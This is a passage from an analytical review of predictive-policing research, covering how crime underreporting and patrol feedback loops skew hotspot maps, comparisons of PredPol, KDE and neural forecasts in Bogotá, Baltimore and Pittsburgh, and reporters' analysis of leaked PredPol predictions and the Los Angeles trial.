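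#### A simpler forecast makes the same error

The researchers repeated the test with a moving average that gives recent days more weight. It performed about as well as the self-exciting model when given data on every crime, and it shifted the hotspots in much the same way when given only reported crimes.

The similarity is not very surprising, because both methods add up a cell's past crimes and give older crimes less weight. The self-exciting model in this study also spread risk to nearby places, but in cells a kilometre wide, most triggered crimes fall in the same cell as the crime that triggered them. A method that used other information, such as where people travel, might give different results.

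#### Dividing by the reporting rate

An obvious correction is to divide the forecast for each cell by its district's reporting rate and then rank the cells again. For example, if victims in Usaquén report 13% of crimes, the software can divide the forecast for each Usaquén cell by 0.13.

Akpinar and colleagues tried this correction, and the number of hotspots in each district moved closer to the true number. But the thresholds for marking a cell as a hotspot did not all improve. In Usaquén, the corrected model marked cells with visibly less crime than the model with complete records did. In Engativá, the correction seemed to move the threshold further from the right one.

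The correction multiplies every cell in a district by the same number, so it can raise Usaquén's share of the map but can't change how Usaquén's cells rank against each other. That ranking depends on which victims happened to call the police. Suppose cell J had 20 crimes last month and cell K, in the same district, had 16. If each victim has a 13% chance of reporting, J is likely to have two or three reports and K about two. K will have more reports than J about 30% of the time, and they will tie about 19% of the time, so J will have more reports only about half the time.

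Dividing by 0.13 changes none of those results, and it magnifies chance variation in the number of reports. If K has four reports by chance, the corrected forecast gives it 31 crimes and may mark it instead of a cell elsewhere that really has 25. This probably explains why the corrected map marked some quiet cells in Usaquén.

Correcting the bias properly would require a reporting rate for each cell. Bogotá has nearly 900 cells of this size, so a survey of 10,000 people would reach about 11 residents in each, of whom one or two would have been victims, too few to estimate a rate. Even if every cell's rate were known exactly, the crimes included in a small count would still depend on chance.

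#### What the simulation leaves out

The crimes are synthetic, so the study measures what uneven reporting would do if everything else went well, not what any police force's map got wrong. The study gives every type of crime in a district the same reporting rate, although the American rates for car theft and other theft differ by a factor of three. Its cells are also about 44 times the area of PredPol's. Smaller cells contain fewer reports, so chance would affect their ranking more.

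The simulation also keeps reporting rates fixed and assumes that patrols don't deter crime.

The most practical difficulty is that the survey records where victims live, while a map has to show where the crime happened. Someone who lives in Usme and is robbed in another district counts towards Usme's reporting rate. This does not affect the simulation, because the researchers assumed that each district's rate applied to the crimes committed there. But a police force that divided its real forecasts by those rates would be correcting the forecast for a city-centre street using the reporting rate of the people who live there, when many of the street's victims live elsewhere. Akpinar and colleagues say surveys would have to record both places.

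### Correcting for crimes that nobody reported

More recently, Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to estimate reporting rates without a local survey, using a neural network with two branches. One estimates the true number of crimes in an area from its past records and from mobile phone data on people's movements. The other estimates the reporting rate from census figures. It uses poverty and unemployment for property crime, and a longer list that includes the share of residents born abroad for violent crime. Training adjusts the network until the product of the two estimates matches the number of crimes in the police records. Forecasts then use only the estimate of true crime.

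They tested the network with the reporting branch on 2020 data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, divided by census tract. They compared it with an otherwise similar network without that branch, using four measures of how differently the forecasts treated white residents and each of three minority groups. This gave 48 comparisons for each type of crime. The network with the branch was fairer in 69% of them for property crime and 85% for violent crime.

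It was usually less accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed hotspots and false ones, its score for property crime fell from 0.543 to 0.444 in Minneapolis and stayed at 0.362 in Chicago. But the researchers could only score the forecasts against reported crime, so a network that correctly found a hotspot with few reports would be scored lower for it. The scores therefore don't show how much of the lost accuracy was real.

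The records determine only the product of the two estimates, the number of crimes and the reporting rate. Five recorded crimes could be ten crimes with a reporting rate of 50% or twenty with a rate of 25%, and the network fits the data equally well either way. It separates the two estimates only through the researchers' choice of which information goes into each branch. If poverty affects both how much crime happens and how much of it people report, the network can mistake one effect for the other. The branch that estimates true crime also learns from past records, which are incomplete.

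One reason for caution is that the paper attributes part of the gain in fairness to a smaller share of minority residents living in predicted hotspots. If those residents' neighbourhoods reported less of their crime than others did, correcting for this should generally have marked more of them as hotspots. Either the network estimated that they report more of their crime than other areas do, which would fit the American survey figures for Black victims, or the gain came from something other than a better estimate of reporting.

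#### Using patrols to find the missing crimes

*Modelling underreported spatio-temporal crime events* (Riascos Villegas, Ñungo and colleagues, 2023) also studies Bogotá, but uses patrols to measure the reporting rate. Each day the police visit up to a tenth of the cells and see all the crime there. In the other cells they see only what residents report. The software compares the two kinds of data over many days to estimate the true amount of crime and the reporting rate in each cell.

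It has to choose which cells to visit, a problem that mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit, after a gambler deciding which slot machines to play. The best-performing method ranks each cell by a priority:

priority = estimated crime + √(3 × ln(t) / (2 × T))

Estimated crime is on a scale from 0 to 1, t is the number of days so far, and T is the number of days on which police have visited the cell. The square root is a bonus that is larger for cells police have visited less. After 100 days, it is 0.83 for a cell visited on 10 days and 0.37 for one visited on 50. The method caps the sum of the estimate and the bonus at 1. An ordinary hotspot map has no such bonus, so it can keep leaving out a cell whose residents never call.

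To test the method, the researchers combined Bogotá's official crime records with calls to its emergency line. Many crimes appeared in only one of the two sources. The researchers counted two entries as duplicates if they were in the same category and less than 500 metres and eight hours apart. They took the combined total as the real amount of crime. After 1,000 rounds, the estimated reporting rates were within 0.2 of the values in the data in almost every cell. At one round a day, 1,000 rounds would take nearly three years, and an error close to 0.2 would be larger than the gap in reporting rates between Usaquén and Kennedy.

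The method assumes that police learn of every crime in the cells they visit, which the researchers call a strong assumption. They think it is reasonable for some crimes in public places. It is much less reasonable for burglary, which an officer driving past may not notice, or in cells where patrols spend only the few minutes an hour that PredPol advised. If officers miss crimes that residents also don't report, the software will treat the cell as safe. The "real" total also leaves out crimes that nobody reported to either service. In the city's 2021 survey, only 27% of victims said they had reported the crime.

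### Ambulance and hospital records

An injured person may need treatment but not want to involve the police, so ambulance and hospital records can contain assaults that police files lack. They can also include people the victimisation survey leaves out, such as homeless people and young children. A department could compare these records with its own, street by street, and look for places with many injuries and few crime reports.

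The American survey gives a rough upper limit on what medical records could add. In 2024 there were 11.6 unreported violent crimes for every 1,000 people aged 12 or over, and 1.4 of them injured the victim. Even if all of those injured victims had gone to hospital, medical records would have recovered only about 12% of unreported violence. Many injuries are too minor for treatment, so the real share must be lower. Medical records would add nothing on burglary or car theft, the crimes that PredPol forecast in Los Angeles.

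Ambulance and hospital records are also hard to place on a map. An ambulance record has a pick-up point, which may be some way from the attack if the victim walked off before calling for help. A hospital may have only the patient's home address unless staff ask where the assault happened. In the Cardiff Model, named after the Welsh city where it began, emergency department staff ask this and pass the answers to the police without patients' names. A patient who is afraid of the attacker, or too drunk to remember the street, may still not give a usable answer.

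## Which matters more, the records or the algorithm?

Anyone trying to fix a hotspot map that sends too many patrols to one neighbourhood needs to know whether to change the records or the software. Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá suggests that the skew comes from the records and would remain after a change of model, because a moving average and a self-exciting model misplaced the hotspots in much the same way. Chapman, Grylls and colleagues (2022) argue in *A Data-driven analysis of the interplay between Criminological theory and predictive policing* that a model can skew a map by itself, even with unbiased data, because its formula contains an assumption about how crime works.

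A researcher can test whether the records or the algorithm matters more by changing each while holding the other fixed, but most studies change only one.

### Can a model create hotspots from random crime?

Chapman and colleagues are concerned about the assumption of a near-repeat effect. They trace it to theories that treat crime as a rational choice, so that offenders return to places where they have succeeded before. Positivist theories instead attribute crime to causes such as poverty or mental illness, which the researchers take to imply that crime is mostly random in time and place. Because a self-exciting model has the near-repeat effect in its formula, they wanted to know what it would do in a city where crime was random.

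They divided an imaginary city into 1,600 cells and ran PredPol's published model on three kinds of data:

- **Random data:** every crime happened in a random cell at a random time.
- **Clustered data:** for the first five days, 2%, 10% or 30% of the crimes went to 32 randomly chosen cells. All later crime was random.
- **Realistic data:** the researchers imitated three months of police records from Hackney, which the paper calls an urban region of Kent, although it is a London borough.

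In the main runs, the base rate at which police recorded crimes was about 30% in every cell, which the researchers estimated by comparing police figures with the Crime Survey for England and Wales. The rate rose with the model's forecast, from no increase in cells at least two standard deviations below the average forecast to the maximum increase in cells at least two above it. The researchers re-estimated the model each day from the new records.

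By day 48, the cells in the random city had split into two groups, and police were recording a larger share of the crime in one group than in the other. In some runs the loop was visible by day 10. The clustered city also split, even though its extra crime stopped after day five.

Chance differences in the early records were enough to start this split. Suppose each cell has 10 crimes a day and police record 20% of them, the lowest rate the researchers tried. After five days the average cell has 10 records, but of 1,600 equally risky cells, about 45 will have four or fewer and about 45 will have 17 or more. The model forecasts more crime in the cells with more records, so police record more crime there and the difference persists. When Chapman and colleagues raised the background recording rate and lowered the maximum, the split did not appear.

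With realistic data, the loop was weaker, but the model also failed to settle on stable estimates, and the researchers call this part inconclusive. They attribute the failure to the small number of crimes, because the model failed in the same way on synthetic data with equally few. One of the runs that produced a loop had 16,000 crimes a day, or 10 per cell. That is about 1,800 times the rate in the Southwest division of Los Angeles, where a cell had roughly one of the targeted crimes every six months. The study therefore shows the loop most clearly in synthetic data with far more crime than any real city.

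#### Removing the feedback

Chapman and colleagues also ran a small test in which police generated no records. Given random crime, the model usually classed all of it as background, which was correct, and produced no hotspots. They conclude that the reinforcement comes from sending police where the model predicts crime. This weakens their claim that the model creates bias by itself, because the self-exciting formula did no harm until patrols began to change the data.

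According to Semsar and colleagues, the simulation also sends police only to the ten top-ranked areas, so hotspots would appear even if the model ranked every area the same, because there were too few police to cover them all. The method Chapman and colleagues published has no ten-area limit, so the objection doesn't fit the simulation as they describe it. It does apply to real maps that mark only the top 20 cells.

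But the simulation's recording rule has a similar flaw. It measures each cell against the spread of the forecasts, even when that spread is very narrow. If the average forecast is 3.0 crimes a day and the standard deviation is 0.1, a cell at 3.2 gets the maximum boost and a cell at 2.8 gets none. Police would probably not treat such similar cells so differently unless a rule required it.

The study is good evidence that a loop can start from unbiased records, but weak evidence that the model's near-repeat assumption causes it. To show that, the researchers would have had to run another algorithm through the same simulation. A moving average would probably have split the city too, because it also gives a higher forecast to a cell with more records.

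### Three algorithms on Baltimore's records

Semsar and colleagues changed both the algorithm and the data. Baltimore's police had begun to adopt predictive policing around 2018, in a city with a long history of racial segregation and of conflict between Black residents and the police. The researchers used 207,447 crime records, after leaving out crimes in places where nobody lives, and compared three algorithms:

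- **PredPol**, in the simplified version that its founders published from the Los Angeles and Kent trials.
- **Short-term KDE**, which uses only the past month of records. The researchers consider it closest to ordinary hotspot policing.
- **Long-term KDE**, which uses as much history as PredPol, about a year at the start. It shows whether PredPol does better because of its formula or because it has more data.

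The researchers tested each algorithm in eight settings, which varied the number of officers (40 or 400), the type of crime (aggravated assaults or all crimes), and the data (discovered crimes alone or both discovered and reported crimes). They ran each setting 20 times and averaged the results, with each run covering 300 days from 1 January 2019.

On the first day the software had all the earlier records. After that, it learned only of crimes that the simulated police discovered and, in half the settings, of crimes that the public reported. Every crime had a 40% chance of being reported, an average that the researchers calculated from national reporting rates and Baltimore's mix of crimes. The chance that police discovered a crime depended on k, the number of officers in the neighbourhood that day:

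chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − 0.5)^k

One officer therefore discovers half the crimes in a neighbourhood, two discover 75% and three discover 87.5%. Police discover none where there are no officers. If reporting and discovery are independent, police learn of 40% of crimes in an unpatrolled neighbourhood and 70% in one with a single officer.

These assumptions make the loop much stronger than it would be for most real crimes, because officers discover few crimes themselves, and a single officer would not come across half the burglaries in a neighbourhood.

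#### Accuracy and fairness

The researchers measured accuracy as the share of all crimes that the simulated officers discovered. PredPol had the highest average accuracy in seven of the eight settings and came second in the other. Short-term KDE was the least accurate in six of them. PredPol's lead shrank over time, and on the last day long-term KDE was the most accurate in six settings.

They measured fairness between racial groups by comparing neighbourhoods where Black residents are the largest group with those where white residents are. The first measure was the gap in the average share of police. The second was the gap in the ratio of police share to crime share, which accounts for differences in crime between places. PredPol had the smallest gap in five settings on the first measure and six on the second. Long-term KDE had the largest gap in six settings on the first measure and seven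 on the second.

The researchers also used the Gini coefficient to measure how evenly police were spread over individual neighbourhoods, again with and without adjusting for crime. By both measures, PredPol was fairest in six of the eight settings and long-term KDE in the other two. Short-term KDE came last in all eight.

More even coverage was associated with higher accuracy, but this may partly be due to the discovery formula, in which each extra officer sent to the same place discovers fewer crimes than the last. If two neighbourhoods have 10 crimes each, two officers in one neighbourhood would discover 7.5 crimes on average, while one officer in each would discover 10 in total. Any algorithm that spreads officers out gains accuracy in this way, which may have helped PredPol. The researchers found no such link between accuracy and fairness to racial groups.

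#### How quickly the results worsened

An average over 300 days can hide a trend. This table shows how many of the eight settings got worse during the simulation.

| What worsened | PredPol | Short-term KDE | Long-term KDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness between neighbourhoods | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Racial gap in police share | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Racial gap relative to crime | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 5 | 6 | 3 |

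PredPol started from a better position than the KDE methods, but it became less fair between neighbourhoods in every setting, and in most settings it did so faster than they did. Long-term KDE usually changed the slowest. Semsar and colleagues warn that the ranking could reverse in a longer run, so a department that judged PredPol after a few months might see only its best results.

Even an improvement in racial fairness could be temporary. It occurred only when police were moving towards the group that had fewer police at the start. If patrols begin in mostly Black neighbourhoods and drift towards white ones, the gap closes and then opens in the other direction. Some runs may have ended before that happened. The researchers did not extend them because the real crime pattern also changes over time, which would have made it hard to separate the effects of that change from the effects of the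 loop.

#### Changing the crimes reversed the direction

The largest reversal came from changing which crimes went into the software. With the same formula, PredPol's patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when the software used aggravated assaults, but towards white neighbourhoods in most settings when it used all crimes. All-crime records probably contain many more thefts than assaults, and the two happen in different places.

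The lists of over-policed neighbourhoods, those with a larger share of police than of crime, also changed. For assaults, Downtown appeared most often, and all the others in the top ten were mostly Black. For all crimes, the neighbourhoods on PredPol's list, including Mount Vernon, Canton and Brooklyn, were mostly white, except for Sandtown-Winchester and Cherry Hill.

The algorithm mattered here too. With the same all-crime records, only two of the six neighbourhoods on short-term KDE's list were white, and only one of the four on long-term KDE's list was. A city that replaced KDE with PredPol would have moved its excess patrols to other residents while using the same records.

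The simulation treats the crimes in police files as all the crimes that happened, so its fairness measures compare the number of officers with recorded crime. If Baltimore's police had recorded twice as large a share of the crime in Sandtown-Winchester as in Canton, the study would count some of the extra patrols in Sandtown-Winchester as justified. The simulated officers also can't discover crimes that the real police missed, which limits how far the records can drift from their starting point. And the study gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate, so it leaves out the differences in reporting that moved Bogotá's hotspots. It can compare how the algorithms behave on these records, but it can't measure how skewed the records already were.

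The researchers also assume that patrols don't reduce crime, and that officers don't become more watchful in a neighbourhood when the software marks it.

### What a more complex algorithm gains

If algorithms differed greatly in accuracy, a department might accept some skew in exchange for a better forecast. The most useful comparison is in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020). Before a field experiment in Pittsburgh, the researchers tested ten forecasting methods on five years of police data, with 206,150 recorded incidents and about a million emergency calls. The methods included a moving average, KDE, two self-exciting models and several neural networks. The researchers tuned the methods on the first two years of data and tested them on the other three. Each week, every method forecast the next week's murders, rapes, robberies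 and aggravated assaults in cells 500 feet wide.

A plain moving average captured the most crime when the map marked up to 3% of the city, about as much as a department can patrol. Most other methods came close, but the basic self-exciting model, the kind behind PredPol, was one of two that did relatively badly.

PredPol won most of the comparisons in Baltimore, but that study measured something different from the Pittsburgh study. In Pittsburgh, a method scored well if the next week's recorded violence fell inside its cells. In Baltimore, a method scored well if simulated officers discovered more crime, and the comparison did not include a moving average. The Pittsburgh model also spread risk over the surrounding area, unlike the version in the Baltimore study. Neither result supports a general ranking of algorithms.

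Newer methods do not always predict better, either. Semsar and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Vivek and Prathap that compared ways of predicting crime counts with the help of Twitter posts. ARIMA, an older statistical method that extends past trends, did best, while a neural network designed for sequences did worst, probably because it had too little data to learn from.

#### Changing what the model predicts

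The methods in Pittsburgh were similar in accuracy, but some spread patrols over more places than others. Fitzpatrick and colleagues measured this with entropy, a number that rises as a method spreads its hotspots over more cells. The moving average had one of the lowest scores because it kept choosing the same cells. The highest-scoring neural network reached 8.42, the score a method would get by dividing its hotspots evenly among about 340 cells.

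The researchers then had the same network predict how far the number of crimes in a cell would rise above the cell's average for the past year, instead of the number itself. The score rose to 10.53, equivalent to an even spread over about 1,480 cells. During the field experiment, this network's hotspots covered 9.0% of the city over the year, compared with 1.8% for the moving average's, even though the police patrolled the same number of hotspots from each method at any time.

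Splitting the map equally between the two methods would capture about 1.5 percentage points less of the city's serious violence than using the moving average alone, a small loss for a map that reaches so many more places. The network's score rose because its task changed, while the network and its input data stayed the same.

It did not remove any skew from the records. Fitzpatrick and colleagues chose serious violence partly because patrols have less effect on how much of it the police learn about, and they left out arrests, drug offences and information about residents. They note that they still forecast reported crime, and that nobody had measured the effect of some communities reporting more than others.

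#### What the developers think

Some developers also doubt that the choice of algorithm matters much. For *Coded Governance*, Lally (2018) interviewed people who build predictive policing software in the United States and Britain. One said that "it makes almost no difference which algorithm you use", and that what matters is how police turn predictions into plans. Another thought the growing focus on accuracy was partly misplaced, because small improvements matter little once a forecast is reasonably good.

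They were talking about accuracy and the effect on crime, so their remarks don't show that all algorithms are equally fair. The usual accuracy test can't show that either. Lally explains that developers often train a model on about five years of records and check its forecasts against the latest three months. If police have under-recorded a neighbourhood's burglaries throughout, the test records will have the same gap, and the model will score well for leaving the neighbourhood off the map.

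Lally's interviews also limit how widely Chapman and colleagues' argument about theory applies. Self-exciting models and risk terrain modelling contain different explicit theories of crime. Risk terrain modelling assumes that features of a place, such as petrol stations, attract crime, so it can mark a corner as high-risk even if little has happened there recently. But many newer systems use machine learning, which looks for any pattern that links its inputs to recorded crime. Their developers spend most of their effort choosing and preparing those inputs. They might add the locations of bars because they expect drinking to lead to trouble.

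Developers sometimes find a theory after they see a pattern in the data. If assaults drop on windy days, a developer may reason that fewer people are outside. Assumptions about crime still enter through the choice of data, where it is hard to separate the records from the algorithm.

In a later article, *It makes almost no difference which algorithm you use* (2022), Lally calls predictive policing a modular technology, which a department can plug into its existing practices and reconfigure. This lets developers deflect criticism by saying they aren't responsible for what police do with a forecast. It also means that customers may be able to override developers' rules about suitable data. A vendor can leave drug arrests out of its model, but a customer can put them back in if the software accepts the customer's own data.

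### Building fairness into the model

Some researchers change the algorithm to correct for skew. Mohler, Raje and colleagues did this with a self-exciting model in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*.

Software normally fits such a model by looking for the settings that make the recorded crimes most probable. The usual measure of this is the log-likelihood, and a higher value means a better fit. The new method subtracts a penalty when the patrols that different demographic groups receive are out of proportion to their shares of the population. In simplified form:

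score = log-likelihood − strength × unfairness

The strength is a number that someone chooses. At zero, unfairness doesn't affect the score. In an invented example, one set of settings has a log-likelihood of −1,000 and an unfairness of 0.15, and another has −1,004 and 0.02. With a strength of 10, the scores are −1,001.5 and −1,004.2, so the software picks the first set, which fits the records better. With a strength of 50, the scores are −1,007.5 and −1,005, so it picks the second, which is fairer.

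*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) reports that patrols can match the population, but the forecasts become less accurate and the largest possible reduction in crime gets smaller. In Baltimore, Semsar and colleagues found that some combinations of algorithm and data were both fairer and more accurate than others. The two findings are compatible because the debiasing penalty forces one model away from its best fit, while the Baltimore study compares different models and crimes. Switching to a better algorithm may improve fairness without reducing accuracy, even if any further gain in fairness does reduce it.

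As with Wu and Frias-Martinez's network, part of the lost accuracy may not be real, because researchers can check the forecasts only against police records. Where the loss is real, it harms the victims of burglaries or robberies that a patrol would have prevented.

Matching patrols to population, which researchers call demographic parity, is a questionable goal for a crime map because a group that suffers more crime than its share of the population would get less protection than it needs. The penalty also works on totals for whole groups, so it could move patrols out of Black neighbourhoods without showing which cells there the police have over-recorded and which they have neglected.

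*A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* describes a milder approach for models with many inputs. It removes inputs that have a medium or high correlation with race and contribute little to the forecast. Inputs that correlate with race but improve the forecast stay in, so the method loses little accuracy but may leave much of the skew. It would not help with a model like PredPol's, which uses only the type, place and time of each crime.

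*Likelihood-Free Estimation for Spatiotemporal Hawkes processes with missing data* (2025) is about fitting self-exciting models, which statisticians call Hawkes processes, to incomplete data. Likelihood-free methods generally simulate data under many possible settings and keep the settings whose results best match the real records. For crime data, the simulation needs a rule for which crimes go unrecorded. If the rule gives every neighbourhood the same reporting rate when the true rates differ, the estimates can still be skewed.

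In *Optimal and Fair Spatial Siting*, the criminologist Wheeler is more optimistic, arguing that people can adjust algorithms to suit their objectives once they define fairness exactly. That is a good argument for building in goals such as a limit on how many patrols one area can get. It is less useful when the goal is to match patrols to actual crime, because nobody can give the software a full record of it.

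### How far each position holds

The case for blaming the records is strongest when they are badly skewed, as Oakland's drug records were. A moving average, KDE and a self-exciting model all add up recorded crimes, so none of them can account for crimes that nobody recorded. Switching between them would be a poor way to fix such a map. But changing the algorithm can sometimes change the skew. In Baltimore, it changed which neighbourhoods got too many police and how quickly fairness worsened.

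Chapman and colleagues found that PredPol's formula handled random crime correctly when patrols did not affect the data, so the formula is not to blame on its own. But when patrols do affect the data, the algorithm and the rule for acting on its forecasts can turn chance differences into lasting hotspots, even if the original records were fair.

Some of a police department's most important choices are what to forecast and how many places to mark. In Baltimore, switching from assaults to all crimes reversed the drift. In Pittsburgh, giving the same neural network a new prediction target spread its hotspots over many more cells. A department could make either change without a new algorithm.

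Whether the records or the algorithm matters more may also differ between cities. *FairSense* is a tool for finding this out in advance. A developer lists the choices they control, such as the type of model and the rule for acting on its output, and the conditions they don't, such as how people respond. The tool simulates many combinations over time and ranks the choices and conditions by their effect on fairness. It does not need an exact model of the city, but it can only rank what the developer included. For example, if every simulated neighbourhood reports crime at the same rate, the tool cannot show how differences in reporting affect fairness.

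## What have hotspot maps done in real police departments?

Simulations can show how a hotspot map might go wrong, but real predictions are needed to see where officers have been sent. PredPol kept its predictions private, but a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to the company's cloud storage, which anyone could open without a password. Reporters at the technology site Gizmodo found the storage and analysed the files with The Markup, a nonprofit news outlet. The reporters downloaded the files in June 2020 and again on 31 January 2021, collecting 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions.

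Some of PredPol's customers were not police departments. One used the software to predict oil theft in a Venezuelan oil field, and another used it to predict protests in Bahrain. The reporters kept only American city and county forces with at least six months of predictions, and dropped any predictions from outside the dates when each force had used the software. That left 38 jurisdictions and more than 5.9 million predictions.

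### Who lived where the software sent patrols

The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, a cluster of blocks with roughly 600 to 3,000 residents. Block groups were the smallest areas with recent figures on race and income. In each jurisdiction, the reporters took the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest, and compared the residents of each set with the jurisdiction's whole population.

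| Residents | Jurisdictions (of 38) where their share was above average in the most-targeted areas | Jurisdictions where it was above average in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 25 | 6 |
| Latino | 21 | 7 |
| White | 8 | 28 |

Income followed a similar pattern. Households earning under $45,000 a year were overrepresented in the most-targeted areas of 27 jurisdictions, while households earning over $200,000 were overrepresented in only eight.

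The typical disparity was moderate. On average, the Black share of the population was 28% higher in the most-targeted areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole, and the white share was 17% lower. Across all block groups, the link between demographics and the number of predictions was fairly weak. The reporters measured it with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two things always rise together, −1 if one always falls as the other rises, and 0 if they are unrelated. In the median jurisdiction, the correlation was 0.16 for Black residents, −0.26 for white residents and 0.27 for low-income households.

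A few areas received a very large number of predictions. In Jacksonville, Texas, one block group with 1,810 residents received 12,187 in nearly two years, or about 19 a day. The software predicted assaults 3,276 times in 614 days at the Sweet Union Apartments, a public housing complex there. Police made 31 arrests at the complex in that time, four of them for assault or domestic violence. PredPol said the Jacksonville police had set up too many daily shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

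Block groups are much larger than PredPol's boxes, so the reporters also looked at single blocks. They used 2010 census figures for 135 block groups whose populations had barely changed. In 89 of these block groups, the most-targeted block had a higher share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block. In one mostly white part of Northridge, Los Angeles, every prediction fell on a block where nearly everyone was Latino. These 135 were only 2% of the block groups, so they may not be typical.

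About ten jurisdictions did not follow the general pattern. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many boxes covered the car parks of shops and sports fields in wealthier, whiter areas. The analysis treated nearby residents as the people targeted by these predictions, although the software was probably responding to thefts from shoppers' cars.

### The company's reply

Brian MacDonald, PredPol's chief executive, said the data were "erroneous" and "incomplete". He pointed to Jacksonville's duplicate shifts and to "zombie reports", which the company kept generating for internal tests after at least 20 departments had stopped using the software. The reporters had already removed predictions from outside each department's dates of use, which should have caught most of the zombie reports. They kept Jacksonville's duplicate shifts because the police there had received them.

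MacDonald said the disparities arose because residents of the areas with more boxes "were reporting crimes at a higher rate" than people elsewhere.

The Markup's data can't show whether that defence is good. Suppose a quarter of a city's residents live in its most-targeted neighbourhoods, which get 40% of the boxes. If 40% of the city's burglaries happen there, the boxes match the crime. If only 25% happen there but residents call the police more often than people elsewhere, those neighbourhoods get too many boxes. The reporters couldn't tell these cases apart because they could compare the leaked predictions only with where people lived. They would have needed a measure of crime that did not come from the police, such as a local victim survey, in each of the 38 jurisdictions.

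MacDonald's argument is weaker for departments that forecast drug crime against PredPol's policy, because few people report drug crime. In Piscataway, New Jersey, PredPol made nearly 9,600 predictions of drug-related offences. MacDonald said departments decided for themselves how to use the software.

In 2018, a team led by one of the company's founders estimated that, if Indianapolis used the software, Latino residents would get two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The team also found a way to reduce the disparity, but it made the predictions somewhat less accurate. MacDonald told The Markup that the company did not adopt this method because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods". He said the company did not send the study to its police customers because it was independent academic work.

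#### Did the predictions change what police did?

A prediction affects residents only if officers act on it. The reporters filed more than 100 public records requests for data on arrests, stops and use of force, but most departments refused. In the 11 departments that released arrest records, police made arrests in predicted areas at about the same rate on days with a prediction as on days without one.

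However, arrest rates were already higher in the most-targeted areas. In Salisbury, Maryland, the arrest rate per resident in those areas was nearly seven times the rate for the whole jurisdiction. So the software mostly recommended places where police were already making many arrests, and there is little sign that the daily predictions led to more. The reporters could not check this directly, because almost no department would say which boxes its officers had visited.

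### How often were Plainfield's predictions right?

Plainfield, New Jersey, was the only department that released enough data on officers' visits to test the software's accuracy. An officer inside a box may prevent the predicted crime, which would make an accurate prediction look wrong. The Markup therefore removed the 129 of 23,760 predictions for which officers had been inside the box during its shift, and tested the other 23,631.

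A prediction counted as correct if police later received a report of the predicted type of crime in that box during that shift. The reporters enlarged each box from 500 to 600 feet across to allow for imprecise addresses.

| Crime predicted | Predictions tested | Correct predictions | Crimes reported | Reported crimes that matched a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery or aggravated assault | 5,722 | 32 (0.6%) | 139 | 20 (14%) |
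| Burglary | 10,141 | about 0.1% | 116 | 8 (7%) |

The success rates of 0.6% and 0.1%, which made headlines, are a harsh way to judge the software. There were about 87 burglary predictions for every reported burglary, so even if every burglary had matched a different prediction, the success rate would have been only 1.1%. The last column is more useful to a department that wants to put officers near crimes.

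In Plainfield, which covers about six square miles, an average of about nine robbery and assault boxes were active at any moment, covering at most 2% of the city. About 14% of those crimes fell inside them, roughly seven times the share expected from randomly placed boxes. The burglary boxes covered up to 3.4% of the city and contained 7% of burglaries, only twice the share expected from random boxes. The Markup judged the software slightly better than throwing darts at a map. That seems fair for burglary but too harsh for robbery and assault, although both results rest on very few crimes.

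Random boxes are a weak baseline, however, because any officer who knows Plainfield would choose better ones. The analysis did not include the useful test, a comparison with a simple count of recent crimes.

The department had barely used the predictions, and officials said officers were in a predicted box only by coincidence. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that the contract cost $20,500 for the first year and $15,500 for a second. Captain David Guarino said the money might have been better spent on the department's mentoring programme for children.

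### The Los Angeles trial and arrests

The leaked files could not show whether police would have patrolled the same neighbourhoods without PredPol. A randomised trial in Los Angeles came closer to answering this by comparing the software's maps with those of the department's own crime analysts.

The trial ran in three police divisions, Foothill, North Hollywood and Southwest, at different times between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, the algorithm and an analyst each chose 20 boxes per shift (in Foothill, 20 for the whole day), and officers received one of the two sets at random. The maps looked identical, and neither officers nor commanders knew which kind they had. After the researchers dropped days when an analyst was absent, 249 algorithm days and 261 analyst days remained.

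Brantingham and colleagues later used the trial to test whether the algorithm's maps led police to arrest more Black and Latino people. They counted arrests in each division as a whole and inside the boxes. North Hollywood had fewer algorithm days than analyst days, so they scaled up its algorithm figures to match.

| Division and group | Whole division, analyst days | Whole division, algorithm days | Inside boxes, analyst days | Inside boxes, algorithm days |
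|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill, Black | 117 | 118 | 2 | 9 |
| Foothill, Latino | 700 | 756 | 23 | 37 |
| Foothill, white | 199 | 218 | 8 | 15 |
| North Hollywood, Black | 241 | 228 | 9 | 15 |
| North Hollywood, Latino | 927 | 880 | 19 | 31 |
| North Hollywood, white | 446 | 423 | 6 | 11 |
| Southwest, Black | 1,887 | 1,818 | 71 | 158 |
| Southwest, Latino | 843 | 811 | 25 | 44 |
| Southwest, white | 110 | 73 | 6 | 6 |

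Across whole divisions, the number and ethnic mix of arrests were almost the same on analyst days and algorithm days. But only 3% of arrests on analyst days and 6% on algorithm days happened inside the boxes, so even a large change there would barely affect the division-wide figures.

Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days in all three divisions. In total, arrests of Black people rose from 82 to 182, of Latino people from 67 to 112, and of white people from 20 to 32, so the Black share rose from 49% to 56%. According to the researchers' test, a difference of this size could easily be chance, so the trial gives no good evidence that the algorithm changed the ethnic mix. But there were too few arrests to rule out a moderate change.

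The researchers attribute the extra arrests to the algorithm finding places with more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same for both kinds of box in North Hollywood and Southwest. In Foothill, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% against 14.9%. The adjustment for reported crime is hard to check. It uses 714 crimes of all types for Foothill's algorithm boxes, while the original trial counted only 22 burglaries, car thefts and thefts from vehicles there. Those three offences made up more than half of reported crime, so adding other types can't explain a gap that large, and the study gives no other explanation.

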